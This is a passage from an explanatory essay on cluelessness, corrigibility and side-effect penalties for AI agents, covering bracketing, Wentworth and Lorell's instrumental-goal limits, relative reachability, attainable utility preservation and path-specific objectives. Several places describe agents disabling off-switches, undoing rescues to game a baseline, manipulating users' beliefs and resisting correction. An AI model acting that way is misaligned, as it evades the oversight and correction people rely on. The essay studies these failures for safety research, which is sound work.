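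The lower end of the range is 20% in the table but 30% in their paper. At 30%, the bed nets could never be better for the future than Make-A-Wish and might be far worse, so by the paper's own definition the donor is not clueless about the future, and bracketing gives no verdict. Lowering that end to 29% is enough for bracketing to favor the bed nets. This fixes the example but reveals a weakness in bracketing. The future counts either in full or not at all, and one percentage point can decide which, although nobody could estimate such a range that precisely.

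The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a more basic objection to principles of this kind, which is that being unable to say which option is better for the future is different from knowing that the options are equally good for it. The children would break a tie if the options were equally good for the future, but the options are not tied. Kollin and colleagues reply that this objection assumes a view they reject, that reasons we cannot weigh still count. Their own case for bracketing rests mainly on the intuition that the donor should choose the bed nets, so people who do not share that intuition have little reason to accept it.

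### How to divide up the effects

An agent who uses bracketing has to decide which effects to group together. In the version that Kollin and colleagues call bottom-up, she considers people one at a time, sets aside anyone if she is clueless about how her choice affects them, and adds up the results for the rest. This can lead her to choose an option that is certain to do less good than another.

Suppose she can make a small grant or a large one, and who benefits depends on whether a river floods. She has no idea how likely a flood is.

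| | If the river floods | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Small grant | Ann 1, Bea 10, Cal 0 | Ann 1, Bea 0, Cal 10 |
| Large grant | Ann 0, Bea 0, Cal 20 | Ann 0, Bea 20, Cal 0 |

The large grant does 20 units of good and the small one 11, whatever the river does. But the agent can't tell which grant is better for Bea or for Cal, so she leaves Bea and Cal out of the comparison. That leaves only Ann, who prefers the small grant.

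Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version. The agent finds the largest groups of people for whom she can tell which option is better, and chooses an option if it is at least as good for all of those groups and better for at least one. Here she can compare the grants for all three people together, so she chooses the large grant. In the donor's case, the largest such group is the two children, so she chooses the bed nets.

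The top-down version has trouble when different agents look after different people. Suppose a fourth person, Dan, gets 1 from the small grant and nothing from the large one, just like Ann. An official responsible only for Ann and Bea is clueless about Bea, so she prefers the small grant for Ann's sake. An official responsible only for Cal and Dan is clueless about Cal and prefers the small grant for Dan's sake. But across all four people, the large grant does 20 units of good and the small one does 12. Kollin and colleagues accept this result, because Bea and Cal together provide a reason for the large grant that neither provides alone. Officials who work separately can therefore both decide carefully and still choose the grant that does less good overall.

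The verdict can also depend on what counts as a single beneficiary. Suppose the donor treats the saved child and the future as one unit, perhaps because she groups effects by country. The bed nets are then worth between −60 and 30 to that unit, and Make-A-Wish is worth 5, so she sets the unit aside. Only the child who wants a wish remains, so the verdict favours Make-A-Wish. Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing people's lives into short episodes, or dividing space and time finely, which would keep the saved child separate from the distant future. But the donor needs a reason to think the fine division is right, much as we would need a reason to prefer one list of colours for the book.

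### Going round in circles

Both versions of bracketing can also rank options in a circle. Suppose an agent has three plans and again has no idea how likely a flood is:

| | If the river floods | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Red plan | Ann 2, Bea 2 | Ann 2, Bea 10 |
| Green plan | Ann 1, Bea 20 | Ann 1, Bea 2 |
| Blue plan | Ann 0, Bea 10 | Ann 0, Bea 20 |

She is clueless about whether red or green is better for Bea, so she chooses red over green for Ann's sake. She chooses green over blue for the same reason. But she chooses blue over red because, whatever happens, Bea gains more from blue than Ann loses.

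An agent with a circular ranking may give up value for nothing. Suppose she has the red plan, and someone offers to exchange it for a copy that is slightly worse for both Ann and Bea. If she refuses, the next offer is green, and if she refuses that, the last offer is blue. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would exchange red for blue. Refusing green would then leave her with blue, and she prefers green to blue, so she would take green. That means refusing the first offer would leave her with green, and she ranks the worse copy of red above green. She accepts the copy, although she could have kept the original by refusing every offer.

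Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having her compare whole plans. Before bracketing, she rules out every plan that requires a choice she can already see is worse overall. Blue has a higher total than red or its copy whatever the river does, so she rules out ending with either of them. Bracketing then selects green over blue. This prevents the loss, but to get green she has to turn down the worse copy of red, even though bracketing ranks that copy above green when she compares only those two.

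The repair also makes bracketing somewhat less convenient, because the agent has to know which offers are coming and so cannot consider the first one separately. Kollin and colleagues are not confident that they have found the best rule for a series of decisions. They suspect that their rule may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information that would make the agent less clueless, even when she clearly ought to gather it.

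## What limits should an agent keep to while working on one part?

An agent that brackets its decisions chooses which effects to leave out of its reasoning. It can also limit its actions so that the effects it hasn't thought about are more likely to be small. The AI alignment theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that ordinary planning already contains such limits.

### Gaps in a plan

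People rarely finish a plan before they start on it. *What is a Tool?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives the example of a drive from San Francisco to Las Vegas. The driver knows which main roads to take but not where to stop for petrol or which exits to use in Bakersfield. These gaps in the plan are subproblems that the driver expects to be able to solve later.

Leaving gaps in a plan works only if filling one does not force changes to the rest of the plan. The driver can pick an exit in Bakersfield without reconsidering the route out of San Francisco, because the two choices affect each other only through a few quantities, such as travel time.

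Many plans have similar gaps, and a tool makes a group of them easier to fill. A screwdriver's maker can't know which plans people will use it in, so it has to turn screws without disrupting any of those plans. In *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell imagine a screwdriver that sprays flames from its handle. It may turn screws perfectly, but nobody could safely use it in a wooden house. Someone who tested it only in a steelworks might not notice the problem.

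Wentworth and Lorell add that nearly every subproblem is easier if the user can see what is happening (visibility) and correct it along the way (correctability). If a drill gives no sign that a screw has suddenly tightened, the user will strip the screw or crack the wood. Wentworth and Lorell do not include either property in their definition of a tool, but they think almost every good tool needs both in practice.

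Even a tool that never disturbs a plan can affect which plans people make. *What is a Tool?* points out that someone with a screwdriver at hand will think of more plans that involve screws.

Wentworth and Lorell think these properties largely explain what researchers want from a *corrigible* AI system, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. On their account, the user still has to decide what she wants and choose which subproblems to hand over. She can't give a tool a task that she herself is confused about, so they conclude that nobody could simply ask a corrigible system to solve AI alignment.

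A commenter on *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* proposed instead allowing side effects that a system's operators know about and have approved. Builders use industrial drills, for example, despite the noise. This rule permits more useful work than a ban on side effects, but operators can only approve effects that the system predicts and that they understand.

### Fetching the cocoa

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* explains where the limits on a subproblem come from. Suppose a baker cares only about baking one chocolate cake. This is her terminal goal, which she values for itself, so she loses nothing if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done.

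Someone who wants to bake a cake has eggs, milk and flour but no cocoa, so she goes out to buy some. Getting cocoa is an instrumental goal, which means she values it only because it helps her bake the cake. If she breaks the eggs as she rushes out of the door, she may come home with the cocoa and still be unable to bake. The goal of getting cocoa therefore has unstated limits, which are that she must not ruin the eggs, the milk or the oven. Similarly, someone who goes out to buy yoghurt doesn't intend to spend all her savings on it.

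The baker's local score is whether she has cocoa, and the limits stop her from getting it in ways that make the cake worse. She can work out these limits in advance because she knows the recipe.

### A restaurant kitchen

The limits become broader if she is a cook in a restaurant and her only terminal goal is the restaurant's long-term success.

1. A customer orders a chocolate cake. Baking it is now an instrumental goal, so the oven has to survive it.
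2. She doesn't know what later customers will order, so she can't list exactly what to protect. She avoids wasting any ingredient or damaging any tool that a future order might need.
3. Other cooks are preparing other dishes. She has to avoid making their work harder as well as her own.
4. The other cooks need to know where things are. If she uses some of the eggs, she has to put the rest back where the others expect them or tell them where she has left them.

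The last of these is a duty to be predictable. She might save ten seconds by leaving the eggs on her own bench, but if two colleagues each spend a minute looking for them, the kitchen loses nearly two minutes.

The cook also leaves clean plates and counter space free for her colleagues, because almost every dish needs them and she wants the whole restaurant to do well. She cleans a counter when she is the best person to do it. If the cake were her terminal goal, she might instead seize as many plates and as much counter space as she could.

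### Can an agent keep the limits without the goal?

Wentworth and Lorell then suggest that an AI system might follow such limits without having a terminal goal at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent that pursues a goal as a means to something else has reason not to make other means to the same end much harder.
2. Plans for very different terminal goals need many of the same things, so they carry roughly the same limits.
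3. An agent that keeps to these common limits will therefore mostly avoid obstructing other agents, whatever those agents ultimately want.
4. A general-purpose mind has to handle instrumental goals anyway, so perhaps all its goals could be of this kind.

If this worked, designers could build a system that stayed out of people's way and behaved predictably, without first specifying everything people value.

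Max Harms objected in the comments that the cooks cooperate because they share a goal. Any two agents that know they want the same thing have reason to coordinate, so their cooperation is little evidence of how an agent will treat those who want something else. He predicted that an agent without a terminal goal would convert the universe into things like batteries, computers and robots.

Wentworth replied that Harms was thinking about agents, while the post was about goals and the limits attached to them. If covering the world in robots would interfere with plans for many different terminal goals, the common limits would forbid it. An agent might still build many robots, but it would have to leave them available for other plans and easy to use.

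The reply relies heavily on the second step, which the kitchen example gives little support. Plans that need the same things often compete for them. When the two cooks shared 8 hours of oven time, the right price was 2 points an hour and the first cook took 5 hours. If the restaurant valued the second dish twice as highly, the price would rise to about 2.67 and the first cook should take only about 4.67 hours. Both goals limit her oven use, but to different amounts. An agent that knows only that everyone needs ovens can't tell how much oven time to leave for others.

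Some needs are also not common to most plans. One commenter described a camping trip on which a friend played loud dance music in the middle of the night. Most of the group saw no harm in it because nobody else was within hundreds of metres, but the commenter worried about the animals asleep in the trees. Another commenter observed that a cook's limits do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their cook might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. The second commenter thought designers would still have to specify some of what the system should care about, though perhaps less precisely. This weaker claim seems more plausible than the original claim.

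A more powerful agent also has less reason to keep to these limits. The cook keeps the counters clear for her colleagues because the restaurant needs their work. An agent that could do all the cooking itself would need clear counters only for its own later dishes. Predictability is also risky when others are hostile, because a thief can easily find eggs that are always kept on the same shelf. One commenter argued that the whole approach fails in law enforcement and war, where every subgoal has to withstand someone trying to defeat it.

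Progress can also require a temporary setback. Suppose a head chef closes the kitchen for a month to install better equipment. None of the cooks can work during the closure, so a simple rule against obstructing other people's subgoals would forbid the renovation. If the closure costs the restaurant 30 and the new equipment earns it an extra 5 a month, the renovation pays for itself in six months. But the chef has to consider the restaurant's long-term success to know that this makes the closure worthwhile. The limits come from the terminal goal, which also determines when to make an exception.

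### When a means becomes an end

It is unclear what an agent with only instrumental goals would be trying to do. One commenter pictured goals as points joined by arrows, each leading from a goal to the goal it serves. If no goal is terminal, the arrows must form a loop. In the simplest case, the agent does A in order to do B, and B in order to do A.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly an agent can go wrong if it values a means even slightly for its own sake. Their example has three states, which we can picture as a caterer's working days:

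- On an ordinary day she earns nothing, and has a small chance, say 1%, of getting a commission.
- If she gets one, she spends the next day preparing, which costs her 1. She can then either serve the banquet the day after or spend another day preparing.
- Serving the banquet earns her a large sum, say 100, and then she goes back to waiting.

If she serves each banquet as soon as she can, a full cycle takes 102 days on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a day. Suppose her accounts wrongly record a day of preparation as a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 1. According to the accounts, she makes 5 a day by preparing forever, but only about 1.03 a day by serving banquets, because each banquet is followed by another long wait. If she trusts the accounts, she will never serve a meal and will lose 1 every day, which is the worst possible result.

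A much smaller error has the same effect. Endless preparation looks best whenever the recorded gain for a day of preparation is above about 0.99, which is less than 1% of what a banquet earns. Marklund and colleagues prove that if an agent's reward includes at least some fixed share of each state's usefulness for the future, however small, this failure occurs whenever the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

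Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for their three-state example, but they expect similar failures wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. It is easy to misread why people choose things, because they often do so for later benefits. Marklund and colleagues show that if someone picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, a common method of learning rewards from human choices can treat that as evidence that she enjoys vegetables.

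The result does not refute Wentworth and Lorell, because they want an agent whose goals keep the limits that instrumental goals normally have, while the caterer has the wrong reward. But limits on side effects would not help her, since she can go on preparing forever without breaking an egg or getting in anyone's way. She needs a reason to stop, which can come only from the banquet.

### What remains to be worked out

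Wentworth and Lorell present their account as an intuitive picture and acknowledge that it is incomplete. According to *What is a Tool?*, showing that different minds leave similar gaps in their plans is a wide-open problem. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* leaves open which features of the world make something a side effect, and whether corrigibility requires anything besides visibility, correctability and an absence of side effects.

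The post proposes starting with a class of optimisation problems and a way of dividing them into subproblems. Researchers would write out the limits on each subproblem, repeat this for other classes, and look for recurring patterns. Wentworth has suggested starting from standard methods for splitting up optimisation problems, such as those that produce shadow prices. The post also suggests training a system to work alongside many copies of itself and seeing whether it learns to respect their subgoals.

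One commenter suggested that an agent may change many things but should preserve the facts that keep subproblems separate. In a kitchen, for example, the positions of the equipment determine which objects can affect which others, so a cook who moves a gas ring next to a shelf of paper towels creates a new link between them. Another commenter tried splitting his own goals into smaller ones and found no natural divisions, though he later said his examples were weak evidence. A third suspected that work on attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve, already contained much of the mathematics.

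No formal version of the account seems to have appeared by October 2026. Wentworth's end-of-year research update, *The Plan* (2025), focuses on natural abstraction, the question of why different minds would describe the world with the same concepts. An answer might help show whether different minds also divide plans in the same places, but the update does not discuss instrumental goals.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) takes another approach to corrigibility, a method for turning almost any goal into one that accepts updates. The agent is judged by predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent updates at no cost, which is meant to leave it with nothing to gain by actually resisting. Harms has instead proposed making corrigibility an AI system's only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he argued that any other goal would give the system reasons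 to resist correction. He called his own approach "extremely dangerous" and said that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility.

A theorem also gives reason to doubt that limits can replace a person who can intervene. As reported in a comment on the forum post *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, it involves two conditions, obedience and vigilance. Roughly, obedience means that the system stops when a person tells it to, and vigilance means that the person tells it to stop when carrying on would be harmful. If either condition fails, then for some goals the system obstructs the person arbitrarily badly. Common limits might therefore protect a wide range of goals, but they can't protect every goal unless both conditions also hold.

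### Checking each step or staying within limits

In his exchange with Wentworth, Harms described two ways to protect the whole while working on a part. One is forward-checking, which means checking the predicted effect of each step on the whole. For example, an agent that builds factories to make paperclips could check whether each step would damage its ability to make paperclips. The other is to make only local, reversible changes while working on the factory, without thinking about paperclips.

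Forward-checking requires the agent to know the whole value and to have a model of how its actions affect that value. It can approve a renovation that a fixed limit would forbid, but it fails when the model leaves out a relevant effect, such as damp from sealing a window. It also takes much more computation when an agent does many things at once, because actions that are harmless separately may be harmful together, so the agent has to check combinations. Ten robots with four possible moves each have 40 moves to check one by one, but more than a million combinations.

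Limits take less effort to apply, and they offer some protection against effects that nobody has predicted. But Harms thinks limits are usually either brittle or crippling. A strict ban on irreversible changes would stop the baker from cracking an egg. If the ban makes an exception for eggs and other ordinary steps, a determined optimiser may find a harmful action that fits the exception.

The agent also has to check whether it could reverse the whole series of steps, as well as each step. Suppose a driver sets out across a desert with enough fuel for 400 miles. She could undo each mile by driving back along it, but once she passes mile 200, she no longer has enough fuel to return to the start.

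Wentworth replied that he did not particularly expect hard limits in practice and had used them mainly to illustrate the idea. He thought agents might instead respect common ways of dividing up property rights, as in the internal market Steven Byrnes suggested.

Harms favours both giving an agent a rough sense of how reversible its actions should normally be and having it stop to ask the person it works for whenever a step seems to fall outside that range. To see when this helps, suppose a project has 100 steps, a harmful step causes a loss of 200, and a check causes a loss of 2 and always reveals any harm before it happens. Checking every step causes a total loss of 200. If only 5 steps fall outside the normal range and each of the other 95 has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, checking only the 5 causes a loss of 10 and leaves an expected loss of 19, for a total of 29.

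The saving depends on how well the normal range separates safe steps from risky ones. If the other 95 steps each had a 1% chance of being harmful, skipping a check would lose 2 on average, the same as making one. Above 1%, the agent should check every step. The agent also needs someone to ask. Harms sees this as a major difference between his view and a system that has only limits. He suspects that without such a person, an agent that kept strictly to the limits would be effectively paralysed.

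### The value of a reversible trial

An agent that can't predict the effect of an action may still be able to find out by trying it. A householder who worries about damp could seal her windows with removable tape for a winter and measure the humidity before using permanent sealant.

Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and does hidden harm of 200 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is 9 − 20 = −11, so the agent should leave things as they are. Now suppose the agent can run a trial that costs 1. If the trial reveals harm in time, the agent undoes the action and loses only the cost of the trial. Otherwise it keeps the change. If the trial catches a share q of the harmful cases, its expected value is

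9 − 1 − 20(1 − q) = 20q − 12

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Act without a trial | −11 |
| Trial that catches half of the harmful cases | −2 |
| Trial that catches 60% | 0 |
| Trial that catches all of them | +8 |

In this example, acting after a trial is better than acting without one if the trial catches more than 5% of the harmful cases, but it is better than doing nothing only if the trial catches more than 60%. If the trial catches half of them, an agent may therefore be wrong to go ahead even though the trial has made the action much safer.

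The trial has to be more reliable when the possible harm is greater. If the harm were 2,000 instead of 200, the trial would have to catch 96% of the harmful cases to break even, up from 60%. It also has to be more reliable if the agent can't fully undo the harm. If undoing the action still leaves a loss of 50, even a perfect trial is worth only 3, and the trial has to catch 80% of the harmful cases to break even.

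False alarms also reduce the value of a trial. If a trial catches every harmful case but flags a third of the harmless ones too, the agent gives up 3 of its expected gain, and the trial's value falls from 8 to 5.

In practice, q is hard to estimate. The agent's records show which harms its trials caught, but the harms they missed may go unnoticed or appear so much later that nobody connects them with the action.

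### Delayed and irreversible harm

A longer trial catches more of the harms that take time to appear, but it costs more. Suppose a trial costs 1 a month, half of the harmful cases show themselves in the first month, half of the remaining ones in the second, and so on. If the agent can still undo the harm whenever it appears, the values are:

| Length of trial (months) | Harmful cases caught | Expected value |
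|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −2 |
| 2 | 75% | +2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | +3.5 |
| 4 | 93.75% | +3.75 |
| 5 | 96.9% | +3.4 |

The best trial lasts four months. An agent that tried the action for one month and calculated no further would reject it, even though it is worth trying for longer.

The calculation changes if harm becomes permanent before it becomes visible. Suppose the agent can undo the harm only during the first two months. A longer trial then catches no more cases in time, so the best trial lasts two months and is worth 2. If the harm becomes permanent after one month, no trial is worth running. Asbestos is an extreme case because the cancers it causes usually appear decades after people breathe in the fibres. A builder who watched for symptoms for a year or two would have learned almost nothing.

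When an agent can't undo harm, it may still be able to limit how much it causes. Suppose the action is sealing 100 similar houses, and the harm of 200 is spread evenly among them. If the agent seals one house first, waits for the result and stops if it finds damp, the harm is only 2. With a perfect test that costs 1, the expected value is 9 − 1 − 0.2 = 7.8, nearly as much as for a fully reversible trial.

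However, a small trial can't reveal a harm that appears only at a large scale. The new link between the two towns, for example, did harm only once many drivers used it. People may also respond differently to a change if they know it is temporary. A family is unlikely to move house because a road has closed for a year, so a trial closure won't show where people would live if the road closed for good.

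## Can side effects be measured and penalised?

A trial reveals only the side effects that somebody thinks to look for. AI researchers have therefore tried to include in an agent's reward a general penalty for changing the rest of the world. Unlike the restaurant cook, who took her limits from a larger goal that she understood, an agent with this penalty would not need to know the larger goal.

Designers want such a penalty because a reward covers only what they thought to put into it. The robot that had to cross a room, for example, had no orders about the vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe the general form of the remedy. At each step the agent receives

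r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is the baseline. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues want an agent that avoids breaking the vase but still breaks eggs when asked for an omelette. Suppose each broken object counts as a deviation of 1, walking through the vase saves time worth 3, and a two-egg omelette is worth 50. Then any β between 3 and 25 gives the right behaviour in both cases. β acts like a shadow price on change, but a shadow price reflects what is lost elsewhere, whereas β penalises breaking an egg as much as breaking an heirloom unless d distinguishes them.

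### Keeping other states within reach

One simple way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline. This measure reaches its maximum as soon as return becomes impossible, so a robot that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead. It considers every possible state z and measures how much harder the agent has made it to get there:

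d(s; s′) = average over all z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

R(s; z) is γᴺ if the agent needs N steps to get from s to z, and zero if it can't get there. With γ = 1, the penalty counts only states that become unreachable, not those that take longer to reach.

For example, a robot in a room with three vases can break them but not mend them. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are eight possible arrangements. With γ = 1, the two measures are:

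| Vases broken | Arrangements within reach | Penalty for no return | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

Relative reachability penalises the robot for every vase it breaks, but each vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, a robot that had broken ten could break the other ninety and add less than 0.001 to its penalty.

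The main test was a small grid in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right. The agent can later push it back, but then ends up on the other side of it. Neither route allows an exact return to the starting state, so the simple measure penalised both equally and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route.

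For each penalty and each grid, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty's strength, β, from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer actually wanted. A designer who had such a measure could reward the agent for it directly. The test therefore shows that a suitable strength exists, but not that a designer could find it without the hidden measure.

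### Keeping other goals within reach

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is practical only in tiny worlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, used a list of other goals instead of a list of states. Their method takes the task reward and subtracts the average change in the agent's ability to reach those goals:

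R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · (1/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and pursued goal i from then on. ∅ means doing nothing for one step, n is the number of goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the original version, Turner and colleagues divide the sum not by n but by the agent's total ability after doing nothing, so that the units of the goals don't matter.

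For example, suppose an agent could score 10, 8 and 6 on three other goals if it did nothing, and 4, 8 and 9 after pushing a crate. The scores change by 6, 0 and 3, an average of 3. In the original version, the penalty is λ times the total change divided by the total score for doing nothing, which is 9/24 λ, or 0.375λ.

The rise from 6 to 9 counts as much as an equal fall would. Penalising rises as well as falls discourages the agent from disabling its off-switch, which would let it keep abilities it would lose if people switched it off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

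Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without causing a particular side effect, which was wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase and leave it safe. The full version passed all five tests, while a version that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch. The full version had a perfect model of each grid and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model also disabled the switch, because the effect of doing so took more than one step to appear.

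Each of the other goals in these tests assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, and five such goals were enough to prevent side effects in the crate test. If wedging the crate puts half of all states out of reach, each goal's best state has a 50% chance of being among them. The chance that all five best states remain reachable is then only 1/32, which may explain why five goals were enough. But if an action puts just 1% of states out of reach, all five best states remain reachable 95% of the time. Random goals are therefore good at detecting a large loss of options but can easily miss a small loss that somebody cares about.

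Choosing the strength of the penalty, λ, is still a problem. Finishing the task ended the run and left every other goal out of reach, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Presumably someone still has to recognise those outcomes when they happen.

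Researchers next tested side-effect penalties in larger worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced an environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. Even a 25-by-25 grid has about 10¹⁸⁸ states, too many to compare in pairs. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks, using a single random goal. The agent completed its tasks with modest overhead and avoided many but not all side effects.

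### Keeping future tasks within reach

In *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and several co-authors returned to the problem by giving an agent extra reward for being able to complete tasks that somebody might give it later. If the agent breaks the vase now, it loses some of that reward because it can't arrange flowers in the vase tomorrow. The restaurant cook has a similar reason to protect ingredients that an unknown customer might order.

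An agent of this kind may also interfere with other people. The 2018 paper gives the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, no future task can use it, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt to preserve its options.

The future-tasks method avoids this by rewarding the agent only for future tasks it could also have completed under a default course of action, such as doing nothing. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent earns nothing for being able to complete tasks that need the sushi. Krakovna and her co-authors proved that in deterministic worlds, where each action has only one possible result, this rule removes the incentive to interfere. In their gridworld tests, the method also avoided side effects better than a penalty on irreversible actions.

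### A vase on a conveyor belt

All these methods depend on a baseline, and a poor choice can make the agent do harm. Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking it off the belt. Researchers have compared what happens next with three baselines:

1. The starting state, in which the vase is whole.
2. The state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing throughout.
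3. The state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing for its latest step only.

If the penalty is measured against a world in which the agent did nothing throughout, the agent has an incentive to undo its own good work. The vase is already broken in that imagined world, so a whole vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. Suppose the agent has earned a reward of 50, the penalty is 2 per step of deviation, and 18 steps remain. If the agent leaves the vase safe, the penalties total 36 and its net reward is 14. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks three steps later, the penalties total 6 and its net reward is 44.

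Comparing one step at a time removes this incentive. The agent pays once for the rescue, and leaving the vase alone after that costs nothing. Krakovna and colleagues found this pattern for relative reachability and attainable utility:

| Baseline | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Rescues it and leaves it safe | Takes it away from the diner |
| Doing nothing throughout | Usually rescues it, then puts it back | Leaves it for the diner |
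| Doing nothing for one step | Rescues it and leaves it safe | Leaves it for the diner |

The middle row has exceptions. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight versions of the penalty with this baseline, including two that measured only the difficulty of return. The agent put the vase back on the belt under five versions and left it safe under two, while one gave mixed results. The two versions under which it left the vase safe did not penalise changes that the agent could reverse. Since the agent could always put the vase back, taking it off the belt brought no penalty that it could escape by returning it.

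A penalty that uses the one-step baseline also has to account for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so comparing only the present states would never penalise the agent for it. The fix is to compare the futures that would follow from the two states if the agent did nothing from then on.

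Even then, doing nothing can be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so it isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have been at least as bad. Following the road would be a more sensible baseline, but it applies only to driving, and the penalty was supposed to be general.

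The one-step baseline also gives the agent no reason to clean up after itself. Suppose a robot opens a freezer to fetch peas. It is penalised for opening the door, because the food would thaw if the robot then did nothing. Once the door is open, the food thaws by default, so a penalty on every change from the default penalises the robot again for closing the door. If the baseline were instead doing nothing throughout, closing the door would bring the world back towards the baseline and end the penalty. That same baseline makes the agent ruin the vase, because comparing states doesn't distinguish undoing harm from undoing good.

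### Whose abilities, and which side effects?

Even with a better baseline, these penalties still measure the agent's own ability to reach states or goals. A robot that locks a family out of their house and keeps the key can still go anywhere, so its penalty is close to zero. The penalty would also be small if the robot put all their belongings in the street, as long as it could easily bring them back, even if it never did.

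The average also gives every goal the same weight. Suppose there are 100 other goals. Destroying a family's only photograph of a grandmother lowers the agent's ability to achieve one of them by 10, for an average change of 0.1. Reorganising the larder lowers its ability to achieve 50 of them by 1 each, for an average of 0.5, so the penalty is five times as large. Krakovna and colleagues recognise that people value some states much more than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. That might work, but the designer would then be teaching the agent what people value, which a general penalty was meant to avoid.

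"Undesirable side effect" may be no simpler to define than human values. Every action has countless effects, such as a slightly warmer floor, and nearly all are harmless. Picking out the few that matter requires knowing what matters to people. Penalising all large changes avoids the need for that knowledge, but it also penalises good changes. For example, a doctor who cures a patient changes much of what happens next in that patient's life.

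Increasing the penalty's strength, β, can't always solve this. Suppose doing a job carefully gains 10 and causes an unavoidable deviation of 5. A harmful shortcut gains 3 more than the careful method and causes 1 more unit of deviation. The agent prefers the shortcut to the careful method if β is below 3, and prefers doing nothing to the careful method if β is above 2. As in the casserole example, no single value makes the agent choose the best plan, which here is to do the job carefully.

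Turner and colleagues have a reasonable reply, because their aim is more modest than defining bad side effects. They imagine designers who give the agent an objective, watch what it does, and then correct the objective. The penalty only has to keep the agent from closing off too many options before they correct it. A crude measure can be useful for this, but only if the agent's own options are a fair guide to what people will later want from it, which they aren't in the case of the locked door.

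Another approach is to infer what people value from how they have arranged their surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this method uses the starting state as its baseline, and they expect an agent using it to interfere when the world changes on its own.

### Removing the motive

Penalties are meant to make side effects smaller. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead try to ensure that the agent gains nothing by causing certain effects. They focus on parts of the world they call *delicate*, meaning that deliberate action can easily damage them and it is hard to say how an agent should be rewarded for their condition. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Few people would want to specify which beliefs a recommendation system should encourage, but a system that gets more reward when its users are predictable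 has an incentive to make them more predictable.

Their agent chooses the action a that maximises

U(a, Z(ā))

Here U is the reward, Z is the delicate part, and Z(ā) is how that part would have developed if the agent had taken some default action ā. The agent evaluates every action as if that action had no effect on Z. In terms of the draughty house, it counts the direct effect of its action but not the side effects that pass through Z. The agent can still change Z, but it can't improve its score by doing so.

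Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. The new agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it expects no reward from the short way and takes the long one. If the person fell in by accident, the agent would take the short way. This objective gives the agent no incentive to push people into the river or to rescue them from it.

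### Why the delicate part must also be stable

Removing the motive is enough only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning robust to unintended effects. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

Suppose an agent can send a voter any of 1,000 messages. If only one would damage her beliefs, an agent whose choice has nothing to do with her beliefs will rarely send it. But if 900 would, removing the agent's motive to damage her beliefs lowers the risk only from 100% to 90%.

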